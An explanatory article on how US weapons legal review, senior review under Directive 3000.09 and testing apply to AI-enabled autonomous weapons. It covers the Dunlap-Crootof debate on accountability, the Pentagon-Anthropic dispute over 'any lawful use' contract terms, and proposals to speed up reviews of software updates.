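# Do legal reviews slow the fielding of military AI? The debate among military lawyers and law-of-war scholars

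## What a weapons review asks and who carries it out

Before the United States armed forces field a new weapon, a lawyer must assess whether troops can use it lawfully in war. If the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself, Pentagon policy may also require three senior officials to approve it. Military lawyers and scholars disagree about how well these requirements suit artificial intelligence. Some hold that AI is already covered by the existing law of war, the international rules on the conduct of armed conflict (also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law). Others want a new rule requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, though "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Some who think the existing law is sufficient still want more rigorous testing, and some judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers of the US forces, defend legal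 review but complain that the way it is now organized is too slow.

"Review" can mean several things, which complicates the debate. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish between legal review (a lawyer's assessment of a weapon), senior review (policy approval by senior officials) and testing (technical test, evaluation, verification and validation).

| Process | Question | Who answers it | Stage | Governing document |
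|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Can US forces use this weapon lawfully, and under what restrictions? | An authorized attorney; in the Army, the office of the Judge Advocate General | Before acquisition and fielding; again after a substantial modification | Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01; Army Regulation 27-53 |
| Senior review | Does this autonomous weapon meet Pentagon policy? | Three senior Pentagon officials | Before formal development and again before fielding | Directive 3000.09 |
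| Testing | What does the system do, and how reliably? | The service developing it, under standards from Pentagon test officials | During development and after later changes | Directive 3000.09, among others |

Wood and Hamilton point out that all three draw on the same evidence. A lawyer who cannot sign an opinion because test results are missing will seem slow to outsiders.

### Legal review

Directive 2311.01, on the law-of-war program, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Directive 5000.01, on the acquisition system, allows only an authorized attorney to conduct the review and requires the department's weapons to comply with domestic law, treaties, customary international law and the law of war. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe both directives in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

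Neither directive sets up a central reviewing office. In its reply to a Swedish research institute's questionnaire, the Department of Defense (2017) said that each service follows its own procedures and that lawyers support weapons purchasing but do not lead it. Army Regulation 27-53 makes the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior uniformed lawyer, responsible for reviews, which his National Security Law Division carries out. The Navy's Judge Advocate General reviews Navy weapons, while a separate office certifies that they comply with arms control agreements. According to the 2017 reply, the Air Force's General Counsel reviewed weapons from that service's most closely guarded programs.

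Legal review of weapons predates the department-wide written requirement that the Department of Defense adopted in October 1974. During the First World War, Army lawyers advised that a new armor-piercing ammunition was lawful. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if captured, according to a 1920 official history quoted by the Department of Defense. The department's law-of-war program also dates from 1974, and VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces it to atrocities that American troops committed in Vietnam, including at My Lai.

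The reviewing attorney works from three questions in the Law of War Manual, the department's statement of its understanding of the law:

1. Is the weapon designed to cause unnecessary suffering, that is, injury beyond what any military purpose calls for?
2. Is it inherently indiscriminate, so that no one could direct it at a military target or keep its effects to one?
3. Does it fall into a category that a specific rule prohibits, as chemical weapons do?

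An AI-guided missile with an ordinary warhead will usually pass the first and third questions as easily as an older missile would. Software matters to the second. If a targeting program could not tell tanks from buses under any conditions, a lawyer would have good reason to call the weapon indiscriminate.

A weapon that fails any of these questions is unlawful in itself, whoever fires it. Most unlawful attacks, however, involve the unlawful use of a lawful weapon, such as shooting a prisoner with a rifle. Three principles govern how forces use lawful weapons. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians.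 Whether a particular strike satisfies these principles depends on who is near the target at the time, which a lawyer reviewing the weapon years earlier cannot know.

The lawyer can attach conditions to a weapon's use. According to the Lieber Institute article, attorneys examine the proposed concept of employment, assess restrictions on use, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives four reasons why AI makes this part of the job harder. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. The training data may be thin or biased. A system that keeps learning after fielding may pick up behavior that no test covered. An enemy can also tamper with the software, or alter a school bus's appearance so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Without a technical explanation,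 a good test record may be, in Buchan's phrase, "more luck than judgement." If engineers cannot settle such doubts, Buchan recommends that the reviewer limit the weapon to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control, and reject it if no condition is enough.

An opinion covers only the weapon that the lawyer examined. If soldiers modify a fielded Army system in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the old opinion is no longer valid and the National Security Law Division must write a new one. Buchan proposes a similar threshold, a material change. He would require a new review for software built to defend a state's own networks if programmers altered it to pursue an enemy into the enemy's networks, but not for a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel. Australia's defense department goes further and plans to review autonomous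 weapons throughout their service life, though Buchan thinks the law does not require this.

### Article 36 and the American position

Many other governments conduct reviews because a treaty requires them to. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances." This covers both weapons that are unlawful in themselves and weapons that need restrictions. The United States is not a party to the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule.

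Article 36 could still bind states outside the protocol as customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice out of a sense of legal duty. Some lawyers see evidence of custom in the protocol's membership of more than 170 states, but the claim is weak because few states are known to conduct the reviews. Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries. Among states outside the protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct them, and the United States has expressly said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

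A second argument starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that this implies a duty to review new weapons. Buchan agrees, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it applies before fielding, not from the first studies onward, and covers only the law of war. McKee and Colclough also find that states' general commitments imply a responsibility to assess weapons, although they too say that Article 36 is not generally regarded as customary law.

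The distinction matters in practice for the speed of American reviews. Because the department treats its reviews as policy, it could assign them to other lawyers or shorten the procedure without breaching Article 36, but those changes would not make an indiscriminate weapon lawful.

American practice is also narrower in scope. The department reviews weapons and weapon systems but has no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, though its lawyers advise on them where appropriate. Buchan argues that software that suggests people or buildings as targets for human officers to consider is a "means" of warfare, so Article 36 covers it even if it doesn't fire anything. The American rules would require a legal review of this software only if it counted as part of a weapon system.

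### Senior review and testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires senior review of a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must do so before fielding.

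These officials check that the people who command and operate the weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. They also check that it will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. They review the risks to people and objects that are not targets, the safeguards against failure and tampering, and the test plans at the first approval or the test results at the second. Both approvals also require a legal review, which is preliminary at the first and complete at the second.

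None of this requires a person to approve each shot. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) treats the idea that American policy requires a "human in the loop" as a myth.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Neither do weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against incoming materiel, such as missiles or drones, while an operator supervises and can stop them, or weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the whole requirement in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon statement from 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. So no senior review delayed a weapon in those years, though the prospect of one may have steered designers toward weapons that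 would not need it.

Semi-autonomous weapons have no such exemptions from testing. The services must test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. For systems with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. Any change after the first round of operational tests requires appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A software patch can therefore require more testing even when it doesn't affect the legal opinion.

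The current version of the directive dates from January 25, 2023. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review it within 90 days. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), still showed the 2023 version without changes on August 13, 2026. Wood and Hamilton were still using that version on September 23, and there was no report of a replacement by early December.

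### One drone through all three

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone with a camera and image-recognition software trained on armored vehicles. A soldier launches it toward a five-by-five-kilometer area, where it circles and dives on the first tank it recognizes.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This drone meets that definition, and none of the exemptions applies because it attacks instead of defending. Before formal development begins, Army lawyers write a preliminary legal review and the three officials examine the design. They will want to know, for instance, what the drone does if its time runs out before it finds a target.

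Suppose the tests then show that the program is reliable in open country but mistakes tractors for armored carriers in snow. This finding matters in all three processes. The engineers have to correct the fault and retest the program. The lawyer can conclude that the drone is not inherently indiscriminate, because it can tell targets apart in some conditions. The lawyer can also restrict it to areas without farm traffic. The senior officials have to judge whether operators understand the weakness well enough to use the drone with appropriate care. The Army can field the drone if it passes the final legal review and receives the second senior approval.

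The same drone could instead be used as a semi-autonomous weapon, one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft finds a column of six tanks, an operator designates that column, and the drone flies out to hit only those vehicles. If the Army builds the drone for this use alone, it needs a legal review and testing but no senior review, even though the hardware could be identical. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites the Altius drone as a weapon that the military operates as semi-autonomous by policy. Such a policy has some force because commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

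Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific target group, and Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify how narrowly an operator must define one. From the directive's examples, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks," Tan infers that a category like "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The glossary already excludes such a category, because a specific target group cannot be a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank.

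In Tan's other, harder example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether it may hunt for them one by one. The operator selected a discrete group, but the swarm must now determine for itself which tanks in the area belonged to that group. Tan writes that this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, the responsibility of the commander who approved the mission is also unclear. The glossary describes a group at the moment an operator selects it but does not specify how long it remains a group.

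Tan would keep the existing framework but clarify its definitions on points like this and extend them to AI systems that plan operations or link many weapons together. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. The scattered tanks are a good example for their view, but senior review is either required or not, and a program office has to know whether its drone needs it. A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose Pentagon policy, legal, technical and military staff advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval.

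## Charles Dunlap and Rebecca Crootof on whether existing law is enough

In April 2018 Yale Law School held a debate on autonomous weapons called "Killer Robots: Is Existing Law Sufficient?" Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force then teaching at Duke University, argued that existing law was sufficient, while Rebecca Crootof, a lecturer at Yale, wanted to add to it. Both had been writing on the subject for years, and Dunlap had first developed his argument in relation to quite different weapons.

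### The case against banning weapons

In a 2015 guest post on the national security law website Just Security, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, Dunlap argued that a treaty banning a particular technology rests on a "snapshot in time." Diplomats judge the weapon by what engineers can build that year, and the ban stays in force after the technology has changed. An army that obeys the treaty may then have to use a lawful but deadlier weapon. Dunlap would instead judge weapons by their effects, and allow any weapon that forces can use in keeping with distinction, proportionality, military necessity and the rule against unnecessary suffering.

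One of Dunlap's examples is the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. A laser that burns a soldier to death is lawful if its user follows the rest of the law of war, and Dunlap asked whether it is really better to be dead than blind. The ICRC had defended the ban partly by arguing that blinded people could hardly work or live independently and that no prosthesis could replace sight. Dunlap answered that many blind people do both, and that engineers were already developing bionic eyes.

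Landmines are a stronger example. The Ottawa Convention bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that disable themselves after a set time. The American CBU-89, an air-dropped bomb, scatters mines of this type, and a force can use it to close an enemy airfield temporarily without destroying the runway. A country that has joined the convention may have to blow up the runway instead, and then relief flights cannot land there when the fighting stops. The case for the convention was that old mines go on killing civilians long after a war, but the ban also covers newer mines that engineers have built without that defect.

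Dunlap's laser example assumes that an army forbidden to blind a soldier will kill that soldier instead, but it might not. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) writes that the ban on blinding lasers may be the most successful weapons ban of all time, with no recorded violations. But Crootof thinks the ban is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because they have so little in common with blinding lasers. Crootof was addressing campaigners who cite the ban as a model, but the point also weakens Dunlap's use of the laser example.

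Part of the argument does apply to machine learning. In 2012 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that robots might be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in as little as ten years, while another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, believed they never would. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons for their inaccuracy would have had to assume Sharkey was right, and if Arkin had been right, it would have had the same fault as the mine ban.

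But a self-neutralizing mine works the same way in use as it did when a lawyer approved it, and so does a targeting program that engineers train and then freeze before fielding. A program that keeps learning in the field can work differently after approval. The legal review of such a weapon is itself a snapshot, so Dunlap's objection to treaties also applies to the approval process he relies on. His objection also has little force against proposals that would ban nothing, such as a common standard for testing.

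### Who answers for an accident

Supporters of a ban had a second argument, which did not depend on the software's accuracy. In its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch wrote that neither criminal nor civil law could guarantee that people would be held accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon did. In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Dunlap (2016) replied that nobody can guarantee accountability, but that the law already has enough tools to impose it where it is due. He added, and Crootof agrees, that a weapon can be lawful even if prosecutors might find no one to charge after an accident.

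Under Dunlap's own test, the person who activates a weapon must have a reasonable understanding of it and be able to reasonably anticipate that it will operate lawfully in the circumstances. He restated the test this way in 2018 in *Autonomous weapons and the law*, a post on a Duke University blog. Suppose again that an attack drone mistakes tractors for armored carriers in snow. A soldier who knows this and launches it over snowy farmland fails the test, but one who launches it over open country in summer, within the limits the lawyers set, passes even if the drone then dives on a school bus for a reason no engineer can reconstruct.

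In *War torts*, a 2016 article, Crootof imagines an autonomous vessel, armed with torpedoes, that patrols a set area for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to show that the person acted willfully, meaning either with intent or recklessly, by knowing of a risk and taking it anyway. If the crew had good test results and followed the rules, nobody was reckless, and a prosecutor generally couldn't convict them of a war crime for the deaths.

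Lawyers have suggested filling this gap with command responsibility, the doctrine under which commanders are liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine fits badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no intentions. Courts could instead convict commanders for negligence, meaning that they overlooked a risk a reasonable person would have foreseen. Crootof also rejects this, because fatal mistakes are so common in war that almost any commander could become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force.

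Crootof's remedy comes from tort law, under which people pay for injuries they cause even when they have committed no crime. A state that fields an autonomous weapon would owe compensation for any serious violation of the law of war that the weapon caused, and victims would not have to prove carelessness, a rule lawyers call strict liability. The 1988 case of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the new Aegis combat system, is a partial precedent. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States never admitted fault, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. People had authorized that shot, so the case was simpler than that of the cruise ship, but it suggests that governments may be more willing to pay compensation than to admit fault.

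Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, raised a difficulty about the soldier who launches the drone over snowy farmland. He thinks courts can and should hold commanders responsible for war crimes committed through autonomous weapons. But many of those cases would depend on proving recklessness, and international criminal law has never had a coherent way to prosecute crimes of that kind.

Dunlap pointed to another standard, the "reasonable military commander," without disputing Ohlin's reading of the precedents. Under this standard, international courts decide whether an attack was disproportionate by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Dunlap argued that an attacker who uses an autonomous weapon unreasonably may therefore be criminally culpable,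 and that this might reduce or even remove Ohlin's problem.

The standard reduces the problem but does not remove it. It shows whether an attack broke the rule on proportionality, but a prosecutor must still prove a guilty state of mind to convict the commander of a war crime. A grossly disproportionate attack can be evidence that civilians were the real target. Dunlap has a fair answer when an American soldier is careless, because a court-martial can convict a service member whose culpable negligence causes a death. But a soldier may have been careful, and Dunlap said at a Brookings Institution event that same week that terrible things sometimes happen in war for which no one is responsible, "because accidents happen in real life." Crootof also thinks it would be wrong to prosecute a careful soldier, but would have the state compensate the victims. Dunlap did not reject that idea. At the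 same event, Dunlap said that states would bear responsibility, mentioned Crootof's work on the subject, and allowed that the doctrine of state responsibility might need a "tweak."

### The debate at Yale

Crootof's paper for the debate was about the analogies lawyers use for new technology. They usually compare it to something they know, and the obvious analogies for an autonomous weapon are a weapon and a soldier. Which one they choose can determine the legal answer. Under the law on weapons, which covers design, an autonomous weapon is lawful if a commander can aim it at military targets and keep it away from civilians. The law on soldiers covers behavior and requires each soldier to tell combatants from civilians. Crootof wrote in 2018 that no autonomous weapon could do that, so deploying one would be unlawful by this standard.

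Crootof also considered child soldiers and animals, which act independently and which international courts do not prosecute. Neither comparison supplies usable rules, because states ban the use of child soldiers to protect the children, and the law of war has almost no rules on animals. But an example in one of Crootof's footnotes illustrates how a targeting program trained on the wrong pictures can fail. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers practiced with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while the German tanks ran on gasoline, so on the battlefield the dogs looked for the smell of diesel.

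Crootof accepts that the weapon analogy, the one relevant to legal review, works for most autonomous weapons in use, but she objects that it provides too little guidance for reviewing the harder ones. For example, it is unclear how much testing is enough for a weapon whose behavior depends on its surroundings. The question is fairly easy in outer space, where little varies. A ground vehicle that an army might use in both forests and cities would need tests in many simulated and real settings, and the reviewer should clear it only for places sufficiently similar to those tested.

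A weapon that learns in the field is even harder to review. Crootof suggests that forces could deploy it only for short periods, bring it in for regular evaluations and resets, or prevent it from learning anything that affects how it picks and attacks targets. Any of these measures would probably need new domestic guidelines, if not international standards. Reviewers could also miss a weapon that is spread across many parts. Crootof writes that each sensor, drone and computer in a network might easily pass a review, even though together they make up a new means of waging war.

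Crootof also does not think the existing reviews work well. Critics complain that some are perfunctory, or that officials avoid review by presenting a new weapon as a small change to an old one.

According to Dunlap's Duke University post, it became clear during the debate that Crootof did not want to abandon the law of war. She was concerned about norms for testing and evaluation, and about the rules on a state's responsibility when an autonomous weapon causes harm that nobody intended or expected. Once the debate narrowed to those two subjects, Dunlap wrote, "we found much agreement."

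Crootof's article, which appeared in June 2018, thanks Dunlap for "an illuminating debate" but does not mention the agreement he describes. Her conclusion partly fits his account. She asks for standards for the training and legal review of increasingly independent weapons, and for ways to hold someone accountable for their accidents. But she calls this "new supplemental law," and she cites Dunlap as a leading example of those who think existing law can cope. They wanted many of the same measures but disagreed about whether these required changing the law.

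Dunlap had a political reason for resisting the word "new." China had declined to clarify how the law on the use of force applies to cyber warfare, and Russia's chief of general staff had spoken of striking an enemy's economy and government at once, with no apparent regard for the principle of distinction. Dunlap feared that if American lawyers announced a gap in the law, other governments would exploit it. His concern is a reason to describe the law carefully, but it does not show that the law answers Crootof's questions about testing.

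### What Dunlap wanted from testing

At Brookings on April 5, 2018, Dunlap was asked in effect whether the law was strong enough. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), he said that every weapon must comply with the law of war, "period," and that specific rules for submarines had failed in wartime. But he then called for a new norm for "the test and evaluation protocol." Developers would have to follow that protocol so that a commander had a reasonable basis to believe that a particular weapon, in a particular situation, would do what the commander expected and comply with the law.

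Dunlap did not want a treaty for this, because he thought the major powers would never agree on one. Brookings's online summary of the event, *How can international law regulate autonomous weapons?*, reports that he favored new protocols under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. But in the transcript, which is better evidence, he rejects the treaty route outright.

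Dunlap and Crootof were not always discussing the same weapons. Crootof counts the Phalanx, a gun already in service that defends warships against missiles, as autonomous when its control system runs without an operator. Dunlap's post lists it as semi-autonomous, although he said at Brookings that it had a fully autonomous mode. By "fully autonomous," however, he usually meant a weapon built on neural networks that keeps learning, and in 2018 he said that no such weapon existed yet. His claim that existing law was enough was therefore about a future weapon that would first have to pass tests nobody had designed.

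He would require developers to run scenario after scenario until they knew that the system was at least as good as a human at judgments such as proportionality. "If we can't come to that," he said, "then we can't field it," and he accepted that some versions of the weapon might never qualify. A service that applied this standard could wait years to field a learning weapon, even with no change in the law.

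Dunlap's ideas about how to meet the standard were less convincing. He suggested that engineers build the law into the "nodes" of a neural network, though he admitted he was not much of a technologist. A network learns from examples, so engineers can't write the rule on proportionality into a node. They can choose the training data, set fixed limits on the network, such as an area it may not leave, and test its output. His suggestion that the military borrow evaluation methods from industry was more practical. Makers of civilian products would face lawsuits if their learning machines hurt people, so industry would have to develop strong methods.

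Dunlap also argued that delay harms people. He asked the audience to imagine a daughter in the Army who dies doing a job that a machine could have done as effectively and ethically. He said it might one day even be illegal not to use an autonomous weapon, because Additional Protocol I requires commanders to choose the means that best protects civilians. He cited Article 51, but the duty is in Article 57, which requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. That duty could favor an autonomous weapon only if tests had shown that the weapon was safer for civilians.

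### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon's new AI strategy directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. This language bars suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. Dunlap had also made lawfulness the standard, but he had tied it to a demanding program of tests. The contract clause limits only what a supplier can refuse. It does not change the rules on legal review or testing, or set out how to decide whether a use is lawful. Senior review rests on a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite, so a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has little power to insist on the present version.

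The clause led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Goes to War*. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons without any human involvement. When the Pentagon asked it to allow all lawful uses, Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk," which Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes as excluding it from defense procurement. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either use, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic sued, and the first hearing was on March 24, 2026, according to Batt (2026) in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*.

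The department has a reasonable point about who should decide. Voters do not choose a company's executives, and an army can hardly plan around limits that a supplier might change. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026) also criticizes the companies' limits, arguing that such "red lines" set a remarkably low bar because they concentrate on extreme cases. But if suppliers may not set limits, much depends on what "lawful" means, and lawyers disagree about that. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues on the legal commentary site Verdict that customary international law may already forbid the deployment of autonomous weapons. In 2018 Dunlap held that they are lawful if they can comply with the ordinary rules. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that governments have spent a decade discussing whether they need new binding rules.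 Dorf concludes that Anthropic had sound reasons to want its limits written into the contract.

The Defense Department's own lawyers settle such questions internally, so a standard of lawfulness constrains the department only to the extent that they are free to say no. Federal law forbids department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that a service's Judge Advocate General gives to its leaders, but it does not guarantee that the Judge Advocate General will keep the job. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that the department wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not try to be roadblocks.

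Civilian leaders are entitled to choose their senior advisers, but the dismissals give the remaining lawyers a reason to worry about giving unwelcome opinions. The Army office whose head was dismissed also reviews new weapons, and a program manager could easily call a lawyer there a roadblock for asking for more test results. The dismissals do not show that any weapon has since received a more lenient review.

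## An enemy disguise and a software update: does legal review cause delay?

Some military lawyers make a milder version of Hegseth's complaint about roadblocks and want faster legal reviews. They use an example from the Future of Warfare and the Law Symposium, a meeting of lawyers and technical experts in May 2025. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon doesn't attack them because its sensors no longer recognize them as military objectives. Engineers can retrain the software on pictures of tanks with tires, but the enemy will soon try another trick, so the troops may need the update within hours. McKee and Colclough describe the scenario in their Lieber Institute article and compare it to the war in Ukraine, where each side quickly counters the other's inventions.

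At first the tires cause a military problem rather than a legal one. The weapon harms no civilians by failing to recognize a tank, and the legal opinion on the old software is still valid. The troops can keep using the weapon against tanks without tires, and if they have a video link, an operator may be able to spot the disguised ones. But until the update arrives, the weapon cannot find the disguised tanks by itself.

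### When retraining needs a new legal review

McKee and Colclough treat it as an open question at what point retraining on new enemy tactics changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects enough to require a new review.

Suppose engineers retrain the attack drone from the earlier example. If it now recognizes tanks disguised with tires and otherwise behaves as before, its intended use and anticipated effects are the same, so the Army could reasonably rely on the old opinion. The change would not be material in Buchan's sense either. But if the software has learned to treat a heap of tires as a tank, the drone might dive on a farmer's trailer loaded with them. Its intended use would be the same but its anticipated effects would differ, so the lawyers should review it again. They should also review it again if the engineers add supply trucks to its targets, because that changes its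 intended use.

Nobody can reliably tell whether an update is harmless or dangerous from a description alone. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a model's training data can significantly change its behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. The lawyer may therefore need test results just to decide whether a new review is necessary.

### What the Army would give up for speed

McKee and Colclough call the Army's reliance on the National Security Law Division for new reviews a "single point of failure." They say it cannot keep pace with changes at the front, where new technology has made it easier for soldiers to modify their own weapons. They think legal review itself has served the force very well so far, and they propose three ways to speed it up.

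One option is to let a unit's own legal adviser write a preliminary review, while higher levels give final approval as the weapon matures. In peacetime, a brigade's judge advocate could draft the review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the National Security Law Division would complete it after the Army bought the weapon. During named combat operations, lower levels would get more power to approve weapons themselves.

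The Army would lose some expertise this way. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field can always review a complex AI system, because they may lack the technical knowledge and have no way to consult the engineers. But he cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert study of the law on cyber operations. Most of its experts thought advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. A brigade lawyer also works alongside the commander who wants the update, and may find it harder to refuse than a lawyer in Washington.

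McKee and Colclough also suggest delegating some categories of review to theater commands, which run operations across a region. In one version, headquarters would approve a base system and the theater's lawyers would check later modifications. This probably suits the tire problem best, because the original opinion could specify which updates it covers. It might allow any retraining that doesn't add a new kind of target or increase false alarms on civilian vehicles. The Army would lose some consistency, since lawyers in Europe and the Pacific could reach different conclusions about the same software.

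Their proposal includes a stricter definition of a substantial modification. A clear definition would save time, but one that was too lenient would help officials who present a new weapon as a small change to an old one, a practice Crootof mentioned in 2018.

The remaining proposal is a board within the National Security Law Division that could set priorities and fast-track critical cases, with AI helping to screen requests. This would keep the expertise in one place but do the least to relieve the bottleneck, because the same office would still write the opinions and each case it fast-tracked would delay the others.

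Michael Meier, who teaches law at Georgetown University, also wants to move reviews closer to the front. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), he recommends delegating them to judge advocates at the tactical and operational levels, with help from the lawyers who now conduct them. Meier was writing soon after Hegseth ordered the services to acquire small drones much faster. He worried that if lower-level units started buying their own drones, some weapons could reach the battlefield without legal review. If that is likely, the case for having brigade lawyers conduct reviews is considerably stronger, even if their reviews are imperfect.

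### A timeline with invented numbers

How much time any of this would save depends on how long reviews take now. McKee and Colclough do not give a length, and neither does Meier. Published figures for the length of legal or senior reviews may exist, but no one in this debate has cited them. Buchan notes that governments tend to conduct legal reviews in secret and often classify the results.

The numbers in this example are therefore invented. Suppose the enemy changes its disguise every 3 days, retraining takes 1 day, testing takes 5 and legal review takes 10. The tires appear on day 0, and new disguises follow on days 3, 6, 9 and so on.

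| Arrangement | Days until the update arrives | Disguises behind |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, testing and legal review in sequence | 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 | 5 |
| No legal review | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 |
| Legal review in parallel with retraining and testing | 10 | 3 |
| One-day local legal check after testing | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 2 |

In the slowest arrangement, the troops wait until day 16 for software that recognizes tires, and by then the enemy has changed its disguise five times. Without legal review, they would get it 10 days sooner but still be two disguises behind. A one-day local check would leave them no further behind, so on these numbers the Army would gain almost nothing by removing the lawyer altogether instead.

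In the parallel arrangement, the lawyers start on day 0 and finish on day 10, four days after the tests end. Army Regulation 27-53 already encourages something similar for new weapons, with legal review beginning early in the acquisition process, including during research and development. But the 10-day figure assumes the test results don't force the lawyers to start over.

None of the four arrangements delivers the update before the enemy changes its disguise, because retraining and testing alone take twice as long as a disguise lasts. If testing took only one day and a lawyer worked alongside the testers, the update would arrive on day 2 and be current for one day before the disguise changed.

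The table's figures also hold only if lawyers and testers can handle several updates at once. If they can only do one at a time, a backlog grows. In 30 days the enemy would use ten disguises, and an office that took 10 days per review would finish only three reviews. McKee and Colclough's objection to a single reviewing office is most persuasive here. But a single test team would also fall behind, finishing only six updates.

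An old update may still be useful, because some enemy units may keep using tires and the software can retain what it learned from earlier disguises. The result also depends heavily on the made-up figure of 10 days for legal review. If real reviews of software updates take a day, the Army would gain little by moving them, but if they take two months, they matter far more than testing.

### Testing and the rest of the bureaucracy

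Wood and Hamilton think testing is a real bottleneck. The tests a review requires can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version of its software. If the review begins only when a weapon is ready to deploy, the military falls behind the technology. If reviewers find a defect, the company may also have to rework every later version it has built on the faulty one. Wood and Hamilton accept that some red tape should go, but do not think cutting it can solve the technical problem of testing machine learning quickly.

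They propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms. A company could consult these advisers during development but would not have to, and the advisers would have no oversight powers. For example, an adviser might notice the lack of farm vehicles in the training pictures before the engineers build three more versions on the same data.

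Such advisers could also help reviewers get evidence. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), note that companies may hold extensive performance data that a legal reviewer could use, but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it. They compare buying military AI to buying a service, because the supplier has to keep changing the software. A single legal review at a fixed point in the purchase suits such a product badly. Because the Army's regulation requires only one legal review before fielding, Meier had already urged the Pentagon, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, to apply its principles for responsible AI throughout acquisition instead of leaving a lawyer to "check the box."

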